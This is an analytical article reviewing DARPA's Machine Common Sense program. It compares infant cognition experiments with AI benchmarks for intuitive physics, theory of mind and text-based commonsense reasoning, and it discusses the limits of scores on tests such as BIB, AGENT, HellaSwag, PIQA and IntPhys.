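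Many of the best-known experiments also leave room for learning, because the infants in them had been watching the world for months. A four-month-old who is awake for nine hours a day has had about 1,000 hours to learn how things move. Even abilities that appear early can depend on experience. Kinzler and Spelke themselves report that three-month-olds prefer to look at faces of their own race, and that this preference depends on the faces in their family and community. Newborns do see a partly hidden rod as complete, but only when it moves in rapid jumps, as if under a strobe light. Spelke takes this as a sign that an early-developing part of the brain is responsible. A skeptic could reply that the ability to do this with ordinary motion comes later, through maturation or practice. The chick experiments are strong evidence that some animals start life with expectations about objects, but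 they do not show that human newborns have all three principles.

MCS could proceed without settling how infants acquire the principle of continuity, because DARPA let teams either build knowledge into their models or have the models learn it. A model that learned continuity from video alone would show that learning can be enough, but infants might still acquire the principle in another way.

A more direct problem for the tests is that infants might look longer at an impossible event because it is busier, brighter or less familiar, without finding it impossible. Psychologists use controls to rule out such explanations, though a control excludes only the alternatives that someone has thought of. In Kellman's experiment, infants who had watched a still rod did not look longer at the two pieces than at the whole, so a general liking for broken rods is unlikely to explain the other result.

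The best-known case of this problem involves a 2007 study in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character, the helper, pushed it up, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Gunning's chart lists judging whether agents help or hinder as a milestone, and cites Hamlin's work for it and two others.

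Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants might have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked toward its goal. She concluded that infants chose based on the climber's gaze, presumably because they could see from it what the climber wanted.

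Other laboratories later failed to find the preference. Hamlin gave Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone detailed advice on procedure for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest test was ManyBabies 4, a joint study by 37 laboratories. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that about 49 percent of infants chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56 percent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The analysis included 567 infants between about 5 and 10 months old, so bad luck in a small sample is not a plausible explanation.

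The idea still has some support. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (2026), infants did look more at helpers. The experiment used a ball scene instead of the hill and measured looking, whereas most earlier studies had measured reaching. Either change might explain the different result. But the researchers interpreted longer looking as preference, while in a VOE test it is interpreted as surprise. Both interpretations can be right in their own setting, but researchers can't tell from looking time alone which one applies.

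The preference is probably either weaker than the 2007 study suggested, later to appear, or heavily dependent on the scene. That makes it a poor milestone for machines, because a machine could match the infants in ManyBabies 4 by choosing helpers half the time, or those in the 2007 study by choosing them nearly always. PIAGET's list of concepts nevertheless includes a preference for agents who help others. The continuity task avoids this problem because physics determines the correct answer. A ball that vanishes in midair is implausible however infants respond to it, so a machine that fails to recognize this has made a mistake.

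## Did the program's machines reach an infant's common sense?

Judging by the public evidence, the machines had parts of an infant's common sense, mostly parts that engineers had written into them. That evidence is an account of the models' errors on PIAGET, papers on two smaller benchmarks about agents, and some robot demonstrations. It is unclear whether any model met the targets DARPA set for the last year of MCS, because DARPA does not seem to have published each team's scores from the later rounds of testing, or a final report on the infant branch.

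### Errors about objects

In PIAGET's continuity task, Moore and colleagues separately analyzed the plausible trials, in which no object vanishes. On average, the models did better on these when the object stayed in view than when it passed behind screens. They also did better when it moved in a straight line than when it flew in along an arc. Some models handled unfamiliar objects better than others did, but the evaluators did not try to explain why.

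The only possible mistake on a plausible trial is a false alarm, so these results show what triggered false alarms. For example, a model that loses track of a ball behind a screen may treat the ball's reappearance as a violation. The bias toward "implausible" appeared in every evaluation of object understanding that the team had run, and it makes success on implausible trials hard to interpret.

Even very young infants seem to pass the test with two barriers, so the models' trouble with screens suggests that they lacked something basic. But looking times are averages over a group of infants, and nobody knows what percentage of ordinary scenes a single baby would find impossible. Psychologists can compare infants and machines more easily by the kinds of mistakes they make than by their scores.

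### Infants and neural networks on the same videos

The most direct comparison comes from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB). In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds and three neural networks on the same animated videos. The agents are plain shapes without eyes or limbs that move around a grid seen from above. Each of the six tasks starts with eight videos in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by two endings, one of which should be surprising. The surprising ending usually looks more like the opening videos, so an observer who reacts only to unfamiliar sights would tend to pick the wrong one.

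| Task | Opening videos | Ending meant to surprise | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, in much the same place | The objects trade places and the agent goes to the other object | Yes |
| Multi-agent | The agent keeps going to the same object, in varying places | The same agent, not a newcomer, goes to the other object | No |
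| Inaccessible goal | The agent keeps going to the same object, in varying places | The agent goes to the other object although it could still reach the first | No |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes the shortest way around obstacles | The obstacles change and the agent takes the old route, now a detour | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | The agent takes the same routes with nothing in its way | The agent goes on taking detours | No reliable difference |
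| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | The agent fetches the key when the barrier no longer blocks the object | No |

The researchers tested the infants at home over Zoom while caretakers kept their own eyes closed. In the first experiment, 26 infants took one or both of the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks. In the second, 58 infants took at least one of the six tasks, and 32 completed all six. Each task had 47 to 49 usable sessions.

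The infants succeeded on the same two tasks in both experiments, but the result for efficient agents is firmer than the one for goal-directed agents. In the goal-directed task, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one arising by chance was 4.0 percent in the first experiment and 4.9 percent in the second, just under the customary limit of 5 percent. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, an early paper by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, had reported that infants in a pilot study succeeded on the benchmark, but the larger study supports that for only two of the six tasks.

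Stojnić and colleagues offer reasons for the other four results. The newcomer in the multi-agent task appeared only in the expected ending, and may have attracted attention just by being new. When the obstacles moved, infants may have thought they were looking at a different place. The key was a tool the infants had never handled, whereas infants in earlier studies had known the tool or had a chance to try it. These explanations are reasonable, and other experiments had found several of the missing expectations in infants, but nobody had yet tested the explanations using BIB's own videos.

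Two of the three networks predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers measured a network's surprise by its largest prediction error during an ending. They had trained the networks on thousands of simpler videos from the same grid world, all with expected endings. In one set, an agent crossed the grid to a single object. In another, it chose consistently between two objects right beside it. To pass the goal-directed task, a network had to combine these patterns and predict that an agent would cross the grid to its preferred object.

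None of them did. On the full benchmark, where guessing would score 50 percent, Gandhi and colleagues report that two of the networks scored about 48 percent on this task. These tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The remaining network scored 26 percent because it had learned that agents prefer places, the opposite of what the infants expected. All three scored 96 percent or more at predicting efficient paths. They appeared to succeed with the key mostly because they predicted that the agent would head straight for the object. When the barrier actually blocked the way and the agent needed the key, they scored between 48 and 58 percent.

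Stojnić and colleagues put the infants' looking times and the networks' prediction errors on a common scale and measured the typical gap between them across the six tasks. The networks' gaps were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.49, where zero would be a perfect match. A hypothetical model that reacted equally to both endings of every task had a gap of 0.14, so it resembled the infants more than any network did.

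This result counts against the networks less than it seems to. The infants showed no reliable preference on four of the six tasks, so an imaginary model that never has a preference will come close to matching them. A machine that passed all six tasks would probably score worse on this measure than that model. The measure does show that the networks were unlike the infants, but it is a poor way to rank machines by common sense.

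Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new setting. The evidence is weak because infants did not look reliably longer when such an agent kept taking detours. The claim depends instead on the lack of a clear difference between this task and the efficient-agent task, and with about 50 infants per task, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

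### Working backward from actions to goals

A group led from MIT took the opposite approach and built a theory of how agents behave into its model. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) presented a new benchmark and the model, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge). Inverse planning means working backward from an action to the goals and costs that would have made it sensible.

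BIPaCK starts with a list of the agent, objects and obstacles in a scene, with their positions, sizes and colors. It roughly rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, using boxes for obstacles and balls for everything else. It then tries many guesses about the physics, such as the strength of gravity, and about the agent, such as how much it values each object and how much it minds effort. For each guess, a planner computes the path that would bring the agent the most reward for the least effort. The guess gets a weight of e^(−0.2*D*), where *D* is the distance between that path and the one the agent took, so guesses that predict the path well count for more.

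Suppose the model starts with only two equally likely guesses, that the agent prefers a red object or that it prefers a blue one. In the opening video the agent goes to the red object, along a path 2 units from the one predicted by the "red" guess and 12 units from the one predicted by the "blue" guess. These distances give weights of 0.67 and 0.09, which make the "red" guess 88 percent likely and the "blue" guess 12 percent likely. The model's surprise at the next video is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, weighted by these probabilities. With the same distances again, its surprise is about 3.2 if the agent goes to the red object and 10.8 if it goes to the blue one.

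The AGENT benchmark consists of 3D animations with walls, ramps, gaps and bridges, and covers four kinds of situation. Two of them, preferences and efficient paths, overlap with BIB. In the third, an agent jumps while partly hidden by a screen, and the screen then falls to reveal whether there was anything to jump over. In the fourth, the viewer must infer which object an agent values more from how difficult an obstacle it will cross to reach each one.

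Shu and colleagues checked the animations with 300 adults, not infants. A typical adult rated the surprising video in a pair higher 91 percent of the time. The figure was 96 percent for BIPaCK and 90 percent for ToMnet-G, a neural network trained on the benchmark's own videos.

Part of the network's near-human score came from a shortcut. In two of the four types of preference trial, the less-liked object was always harder to reach, so the network could succeed by predicting that the agent would avoid the harder route. It got 100 percent on those two types, but only 57 and 67 percent on the other two.

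The gap widened when the researchers trained the models without one type of trial and then tested them on that type. BIPaCK's average fell only to 94 percent, but the network's fell to 65 percent. In one of these tests, the surprising video showed an agent moving straight through a wall. The network ordered only 5 percent of those pairs correctly, so it nearly always rated passing through the wall as less surprising. BIPaCK ordered all of them correctly.

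MIT researchers soon applied the same idea to BIB. The model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each agent has its own preferences and its own degree of efficiency. It starts by giving an agent a 50 percent chance of choosing each of two objects. After clearly seeing the agent choose the red one eight times, it puts the probability of red next time at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent. For a new agent, it starts again at 50 percent. The model scored 99.7 percent on the goal-directed task and 99.2 percent on the multi-agent task, where the three networks had scored about 50 percent. Its lowest score on any part of the benchmark was 94.9 percent.

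### Is the comparison fair?

The Bayesian models had several advantages over the networks. The BIB model received the exact positions of agents and objects from data files, while the networks had to work from images. BIPaCK's scores likewise depend on exact information from the simulator. The BIB model also contained a planner, a rule that agents drop goals they cannot reach, and knowledge of what keys and locks do, each of which helps with something the benchmark tests. The researchers tuned the model's plausibility ratings on 220 artificial episodes similar to those in the test. They created these episodes because BIB's training videos contain no implausible endings, so the networks had never seen one.

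The first advantage may matter least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a version that worked out the objects' positions from 3D observations and did about as well on DARPA's edition of the benchmark, though they give no scores for it. The built-in knowledge matters more. It also makes the AGENT tests that leave a type of trial out of training much easier for BIPaCK, which needs training only to adjust its settings. BIPaCK loses some data in these tests but keeps its knowledge of planning and solid objects, whereas the network had to learn about both from the videos.

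DARPA allowed teams to build in knowledge. If core knowledge theory is right, infants also start with some, so a built-in planner does not make the comparison unfair. But an infant can apply its expectations in any room, without anyone first listing the objects there or writing rules for the locks. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D reconstruction and a model of the physics, which may not be available for real scenes.

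The Bayesian model's results also differed from the infants'. It scored 99 percent or more on the multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks, where the infants who took the same test did not show the expectations the tasks were designed to detect. The test's correct answers reflect what psychologists think infants know, based on many earlier experiments.

The comparison is therefore a fair test of the theory. A few assumptions about preferences, effort and solid objects are enough to produce the right judgments, and the networks did not learn those assumptions from their training. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether a machine can acquire common sense, because designers built the important parts into one group of models, and the other group consisted of small networks that had only a tiny, artificial grid world to learn from. The networks' results are also weak evidence about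 what learning could achieve with more data.

### The robots

In June 2022 DARPA announced that MCS researchers had improved robots' walking, carrying and grasping, with all the training done in simulation (DARPA, 2022). Simulation suits such skills because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that earn a reward.

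Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a method called rapid motor adaptation for four-legged robots. A robot trained this way relies on proprioception, the sense of its own position and movement. If a foot slides or sinks more than usual, the robot's joints end up in unexpected positions, and it can adjust its next steps without seeing the ground. One robot with no vision system crossed slippery, leaf-covered steps. The researchers gave it no example movements to copy and didn't train it further after moving it from the simulator to the real world.

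Oregon State University trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, to carry loads that shift, such as sloshing liquids. After training in simulation, it could walk on a treadmill for several minutes with four types of load. Before the training, it fell immediately.

For the third skill, University of Utah researchers on the Oregon State team trained robots with multi-fingered hands to grasp objects they had never encountered. The robots succeeded more than 93 percent of the time in the real world, compared with 78 percent for existing methods. DARPA's announcement doesn't give the number of objects or grasping attempts, or any success rates for walking or carrying, so it is better evidence that the methods worked than of how reliable they were.

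These robots seem to owe little to theories of infant cognition. DARPA introduced them by pointing out that infants, too, must learn from experience, and called Cassie's new skills "commonsense behaviors." But core knowledge theory is about expectations, such as those infants have about a ball behind a screen, and a robot doesn't need these to cross wet leaves by feel. The Berkeley method didn't even use built-in knowledge about how to walk. Engineers probably would not have needed developmental psychologists to suggest learning to walk by practicing and falling, as toddlers do.

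Grasping unfamiliar objects is closer to the program's idea, since DARPA wanted models to learn the properties of new objects and use them. Apart from that, the results look more like progress toward SAIL-ON's goal of coping with changed conditions. They are probably also the infant branch's most useful results for the military. DARPA mentioned robots that carry loads for troops, and Howard Shrobe, who managed MCS at the time, stressed that the prototypes could deal with surprises without many sensors.

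### Moore's later view

David Moore, one of the psychologists who designed PIAGET, later gave a talk he called a "post-mortem evaluation" of MCS. In the abstract for *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, he promised to discuss weaknesses of current AI that the program had highlighted, but he did not name them.

The journalist John Markoff interviewed him about evaluating the program in *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Human Centered. According to the producers' summary, tools built on LLMs still lack a baby's ability to generalize to new situations without words or further training. That ability is close to the standard Moore and his colleagues had set for MCS systems in their paper on PIAGET. The judgment is general, though, and the summary cites no test that a language model failed.

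Moore recommended *A Dynamic Systems Approach to the Development of Cognition and Action*, a 1994 book by Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, for further reading. They argue that children's abilities come from the interaction of body, action and surroundings rather than from innate knowledge. Moore may not agree with them, but if they are right, a robot that learns by stumbling may develop more like an infant than a model that starts with a planner and a physics simulator.

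## What became of the attempt to learn common sense from text?

Teams in the other branch of MCS tried to teach machines common sense from text, without reference to bodies or infants. They were to build a service that learns from the Web "like a research librarian," as Gunning put it, and answers everyday questions. The work went well by DARPA's own measure, and by the spring of 2021 a language model had passed the 2023 target on the text tests. But the progress came mostly from larger language models, and the scores are weaker evidence of common sense than DARPA had hoped.

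### A target overtaken before the start

DARPA let teams choose their method, whether writing knowledge by hand, extracting it from web pages, collecting it from volunteers or training a model. Every six months they would submit their systems to a leaderboard at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which would run them on hidden questions. Teams would see only their total scores and get a limited number of attempts, so that they could not tune their systems to the test.

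The plan listed five sets of questions, on what happens next in a described scene, what happens next in a pictured one, which explanation best fits some observations, how to do things with everyday objects, and how people behave. DARPA wanted 50 percent correct on every set in the first year, then 60, 70 and 80 percent.

Only the first set, SWAG, existed when DARPA published the plan in October 2018. It is the test with the woman at the piano, on which the best models had scored about 55 percent and Gunning hoped for 70 to 75. That same month, Google researchers published BERT, a general-purpose language model. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT soon scored over 86 percent on SWAG, compared with 88 percent for people. BERT had therefore passed the fourth-year target for SWAG before the program was due to start.

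The targets were also less demanding than they look. The explanation and everyday-object tests turned out to offer two answer choices per question, so random guessing would meet the first-year target on both. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 80 percent.

### How BERT did it, and what adversarial filtering changed

Zellers and colleagues, who had built SWAG, investigated how BERT had scored so high on it. When they removed the description of the scene and left only the four possible endings, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7 to 74.8 percent, although the endings alone should have given it little information. When they kept the scene but shuffled the words within each ending, accuracy fell by less than 10 points. With both changes, BERT still scored 60.4 percent, more than the best earlier system had scored on the full questions.

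People had written SWAG's right endings and an older language model had written the wrong ones, and BERT did well largely by learning to tell the two styles apart. It needed thousands of practice questions to do so, which also suggests that it was learning about SWAG more than about the world.

HellaSwag, the replacement, uses a stronger language model to write the wrong endings and a procedure called adversarial filtering to choose among them:

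1. The language model writes many wrong endings for each scene.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier, here BERT, to spot the real endings in one part.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily.
4. They repeat this with new splits until the classifier stops getting worse.
5. People then remove any "wrong" ending that sounds right.

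BERT scored 47.3 percent on the resulting questions, and people scored 95.6 percent. A variant of the method, called AFLite, discards whole questions instead of replacing answers. It trains simple classifiers on BERT's internal representation of each question and drops the questions whose answers the classifiers can predict.

Filtering lowers scores most for the model used to do it. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) report in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* that BERT scored 88 percent on the explanation test before filtering and about 69 percent after it. When they filtered with GPT, an early OpenAI model, GPT scored below 53 percent and BERT scored 72. Filtering removes the questions BERT got right through knowledge as well as those it got right from a quirk of style. Some of the low scores on the new tests therefore probably understated BERT's knowledge, although its 86 percent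 on SWAG had overstated it.

### The questions

| Test | Sample question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive inference | Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. What happened? | The store had only corn tortillas | The cashier was rude |
| Physical interaction (PIQA) | How do I find something I lost on the carpet? | Put a hair net over the end of the vacuum cleaner and turn it on | Put a solid seal over the end and turn it on |
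| Social interaction (Social IQa) | Alex spills the food she has just made all over the floor. What will she want to do next? | Mop up | Taste the food, or run around in the mess |
| WinoGrande | The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large. | Trophy | Suitcase |
| HellaSwag | A woman has a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. What happens next? | She gets the dog wet and it runs away again | Three machine-written endings |

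Abductive inference is reasoning to the most plausible explanation. The tortilla question requires a model to consider both facts together, since a rude cashier is the likelier reason for a random shopper to leave frustrated. In WinoGrande, one word decides the answer: if "large" becomes "small," the suitcase is the problem. (The trophy sentence comes from an older test, and *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) uses it to illustrate WinoGrande's format.)

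MCS helped pay for the abductive test, PIQA and Social IQa, according to the three papers' acknowledgements. The HellaSwag paper credits a different DARPA program, Communicating with Computers. Neither HellaSwag nor WinoGrande was on DARPA's original list, though both became standard measures of the same ability.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tested RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT. RoBERTa did well when two answers differed only in the word "spoon," but its accuracy was close to chance when they differed in "before" and "after" or "top" and "bottom." *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a question in which Alex beats a stronger opponent at arm wrestling. Asked how Alex would feel, BERT chose "ashamed," which suits the loser. BERT seemed to link words that often occur together without keeping track of who had done what.

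### Knowledge graphs

One remedy was to give the model the missing knowledge explicitly, using a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items. ATOMIC, a graph from AI2 and the University of Washington, covers 24,000 short events and nine kinds of inference about each. For the event "X pays for Y's ___," it records that X is generous, that X needs money beforehand, that X will be thanked and that Y will want to see X again.

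No graph can list every event, and ATOMIC's short phrases rarely match the wording of a question. COMET, a language model trained on ATOMIC's entries, addresses both problems because it can produce the same nine kinds of inference for events the graph does not contain. From "Carl left the store very frustrated," it can infer what Carl probably wanted and what he may do next.

It is less clear that this helped. Bhagavatula and colleagues asked GPT-2, another OpenAI model, to explain pairs of observations, and people judged about 42 percent of its explanations acceptable. Adding COMET's inferences as text lowered the figure to 38 percent, while adding them as numerical vectors raised it to about 45 percent. People accepted 96 percent of explanations written by other people.

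The University of Southern California's MCS project, MOWGLI, took the graph approach further. Its researchers merged ATOMIC with several other sources into one Commonsense Knowledge Graph. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues turned such graphs into practice questions for RoBERTa (*Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, 2021). Training on these questions raised RoBERTa's score on the Social IQa test from about 47 to 63 percent, without using any of the test's own practice questions. RoBERTa reached about 77 percent when it trained on Social IQa's questions instead. The comparison also favors the graph, because AI2's researchers had based Social IQa's questions on events in ATOMIC.

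### One model, many tests

The other remedy was to train a single language model on many common-sense tests at once. Early results suggested this would work. Sap and colleagues trained BERT on Social IQa and then on a small, older test about causes and effects. It averaged 80.1 percent on the older test, compared with 75.0 percent without the Social IQa training. Bhagavatula and colleagues saw similar gains on small tests after training on abductive questions, but none on HellaSwag, which already had plenty of training data.

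AI2's researchers built on this in *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021). RAINBOW is a collection of six tests, the five in the table above and one of reading comprehension. UNICORN is Google's T5 language model after further training on RAINBOW. It has 11 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 340 million in the larger version of BERT. The researchers also added ATOMIC and another knowledge graph to the training and found that this made little difference.

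| Test | Guessing | Best model in the test's own paper | UNICORN, 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive inference | 50% | 68.9% | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| PIQA | 50% | 77.1% | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 64.5% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79.1% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% | 93.9% | 95.6% |

In March 2021, less than halfway through the program, UNICORN scored above 80 percent on all of these tests except the one with pictures, which it did not take. Progress had been much faster than the test builders expected. Sap and colleagues had estimated that BERT would need nearly a million practice questions to pass 80 percent on Social IQa, which has about 33,000. Zellers and colleagues had extrapolated that human-level performance on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of computing on one graphics processor. They noted that this assumed no better algorithms,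 but better algorithms and larger models arrived within two years.

Unlike UNICORN, OpenAI's GPT-3 had no special training in common sense. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, given a handful of examples before each question, scored 82.8 percent on PIQA, 79.3 on HellaSwag and 77.7 on WinoGrande. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's scores as 95.3 percent on HellaSwag and 87.5 on WinoGrande. General models without a common-sense component therefore passed DARPA's final target on PIQA in 2020 and on HellaSwag and WinoGrande by March 2023, before the program's planned end.

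Language models took longer to do well on social questions. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 55 percent on Social IQa, below the 60 percent that DARPA had wanted by the second year. OpenAI reported no Social IQa or abductive reasoning scores for GPT-3 or GPT-4, so its published results don't show that general models met all of the program's targets while the program was running.

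### What the high scores mean

The human scores are probably higher than a typical person would get. On the abductive test, three people answered each question and the majority answer was scored. If each person is right 82 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 91 percent of the time. UNICORN, which scored 87.3 percent, may therefore do better than a typical individual. For PIQA, the researchers also chose people who had scored at least 90 percent on a qualifying test.

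Some of the questions are bad. Bisk and colleagues found that a few of RoBERTa's "mistakes" on PIQA were correct. HellaSwag is much worse. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, checked a sample in 2022 and reported errors in 36 percent of it. Many of these are clumsy or ungrammatical sentences that a reader can often still understand. But when two endings are equally sensible, a model that nearly always picks the one marked correct is probably relying on style or memory.

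Style remains a problem even after filtering. In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov and colleagues removed the question or replaced it with meaningless text, so the models had only the possible endings to go on. More than 65 percent of the models' choices stayed the same, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance. Zellers and colleagues had found this weakness in SWAG and designed HellaSwag to remove it, but their filter, which had worked against the models of 2019, could not account for later ones.

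The effect of leaked answers is harder to measure. DARPA's leaderboard kept the official answers secret, but many questions came from public web pages. Of HellaSwag's 70,000 scenes, 45,000 are from the how-to site WikiHow, and the right ending is the text that came next on the site, so a model trained on the Web may well have seen it. PIQA's writers took their ideas from another how-to site, and OpenAI found some overlap with GPT-3's training text in 29 percent of PIQA's questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-3 scored about 3 points lower. That drop would leave it roughly at DARPA's target and still far above chance, so leaks can explain only a small part of GPT-3's PIQA score.

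Bisk and colleagues raised a more basic objection in advance. They expected that someone would eventually match people on PIQA through heavy training on similar text, and wrote that this was "very much *not the point*." They thought a machine should learn about the physical world by interacting with it, and no score can refute a claim about how a machine ought to learn. But they also doubted that text contained enough physical knowledge, since people seldom write down that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. The later scores are evidence against that doubt, provided that they hold up on questions the models could not have seen.

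### Fresh questions

Prunty, O’Flynn and colleagues tested this with new questions in *INTUIT*. Specialists at the University of Cambridge wrote 24 story templates without help from a language model, and a program filled them in to produce 5,760 variations. In one story, someone either sets a glass ornament down gently or drops it, and the reader must predict what happens. The possible answers are the same in both versions, so a model cannot succeed by learning which answer usually sounds right. Other stories add a second inference, such as whether the owner will be upset, which depends on the ornament's value.

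The study compared 147 people with four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering. On stories with one inference, people scored about 86 percent. GPT-4o scored about 3 points lower overall, and the small models scored lower still. On the harder stories with two inferences, GPT-4o matched people or did slightly better, while the small models trailed by 5 to 12 points.

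Prunty and colleagues conclude that the intuitive reasoning abilities of OpenAI's flagship models "remain inferior to those of humans." That is a strong conclusion to draw about GPT-4o from a 3-point gap on one half of the test and no reliable gap on the other. The result is better evidence that GPT-4o had not merely memorized old benchmarks leaked into its training data, since a model that had would have done far worse on stories it had never seen.

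The models were weaker in some areas than their averages suggest. All four trailed people by more on questions about what objects are for and what characters intend, though they did relatively well on feelings. When only the second inference in a story changed the outcome, their scores fell by 15 to 34 points more than people's did. Typing errors also lowered GPT-4o's scores, by up to 6 points for swapped letters and up to 5 for random capitals, but nobody tested people on the garbled versions.

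One result casts some doubt on the test. GPT-4o answered only 59 percent of the simple background questions correctly, such as which objects in a story are fragile, yet did much better on the stories that depend on such facts. The background questions had an extra option, that there was not enough information to know, and GPT-4o may have chosen it too readily. People did not take this part of the test, so it is hard to tell whether the low score was due to the model or the wording.

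OpenAI has since replaced all four models with stronger ones, whose INTUIT scores seem not to have been published. A gap as small as GPT-4o's has probably closed, but the trouble with intentions and second inferences could have lasted longer. Researchers still use the tests from 2019. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of a new training method, evaluates models on a set that includes 400 questions from the abductive test. The 2019 tests can still show that a model has become worse at everyday reasoning, but they leave little room to measure improvement.

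## Do newer video and robot models pass the tests set for infants?

Video may contain physical knowledge that people seldom write down. Meta's V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos, with no built-in knowledge of objects. In 2025 it picked out the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, a benchmark designed as the first evaluation for MCS. On a harder version released a few months later, it scored 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 96 percent for people. Experiments in 2026 also cast doubt on the scoring method, because a model's error can depend on how an object moves rather than on whether the movement is possible.

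### Turning prediction errors into surprise

One way to train a video model without labels is to hide part of a video and have the model fill in the missing pixels. But some details are unpredictable, such as the flicker of leaves in the wind, and a model that puts a ball in the right place with the wrong texture can still have a large error. In *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) report that their early pixel-predicting models failed to produce convincing motion, especially for small objects on busy backgrounds. They switched to predicting masks, which only label each part of the image as object, screen or background.

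V-JEPA learns its own simplified description of a video, as Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. An encoder network turns the video into features, lists of numbers that summarize each part of a clip. A predictor network estimates the features of parts that the researchers have masked. Training the two together tends to make the encoder keep what is predictable and drop the rest.

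To test the model, researchers give it the first few frames of a clip and have it predict the features of the frames that follow. They then compare the prediction with the features the encoder computes from the real frames:

surprise = average of |predicted feature − actual feature|

If the model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for three features and the actual values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, its surprise score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.2. The researchers calculate this score for two matched clips, one possible and one impossible, and count the model as correct if the impossible clip scores higher.

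The method assumes that a larger error reflects a violation of physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this assumption on V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, with animations of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. It is physically impossible for it to stop over the gap or fall through the platform.

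In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, which is correct for the gap but backward for the platform. Hristov and colleagues also set a single error cutoff above which a clip counted as impossible. With that cutoff, V-JEPA 2 classified 81 percent of the gap clips correctly but 27 percent of the platform clips, an average of 54 percent. It classified every clip in which the ball landed normally on the platform as impossible. False alarms were also the typical mistake of the MCS systems.

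This result covers only one model and one kind of scene, and a model trained on videos of real balls, which usually bounce, may predict a dead stop poorly. But if the researchers had tested only the gap, V-JEPA 2 would have seemed to understand support. In another experiment, they repeated a single frame for the length of a clip, so that nothing moved, and the average error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model rose.

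Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether a model's error rises in the right part of the picture. They marked where and when each violation becomes visible, and recalculated the scores from those patches alone. For one model, trained on head-camera videos of infants and young children, the local and whole-clip scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs early in training. In 19 of these, only the whole-clip score was right, so the usual method would have given the model credit for errors elsewhere in the scene. The two scores agreed on about 89 percent of pairs by the end of training, but they had agreed just as often before training began, so agreement alone is not a sign of understanding.

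### From IntPhys to IntPhys 2

IntPhys tests three principles: objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Riochet and colleagues made its clips in sets of four. In one set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. A clip is possible only if the number stays the same. All four clips reuse the same images in different combinations, so no single frame shows whether a clip is possible. When the number changed in plain view, the mask-predicting models were wrong in 7 to 17 percent of sets. When it changed behind the screen, they were wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

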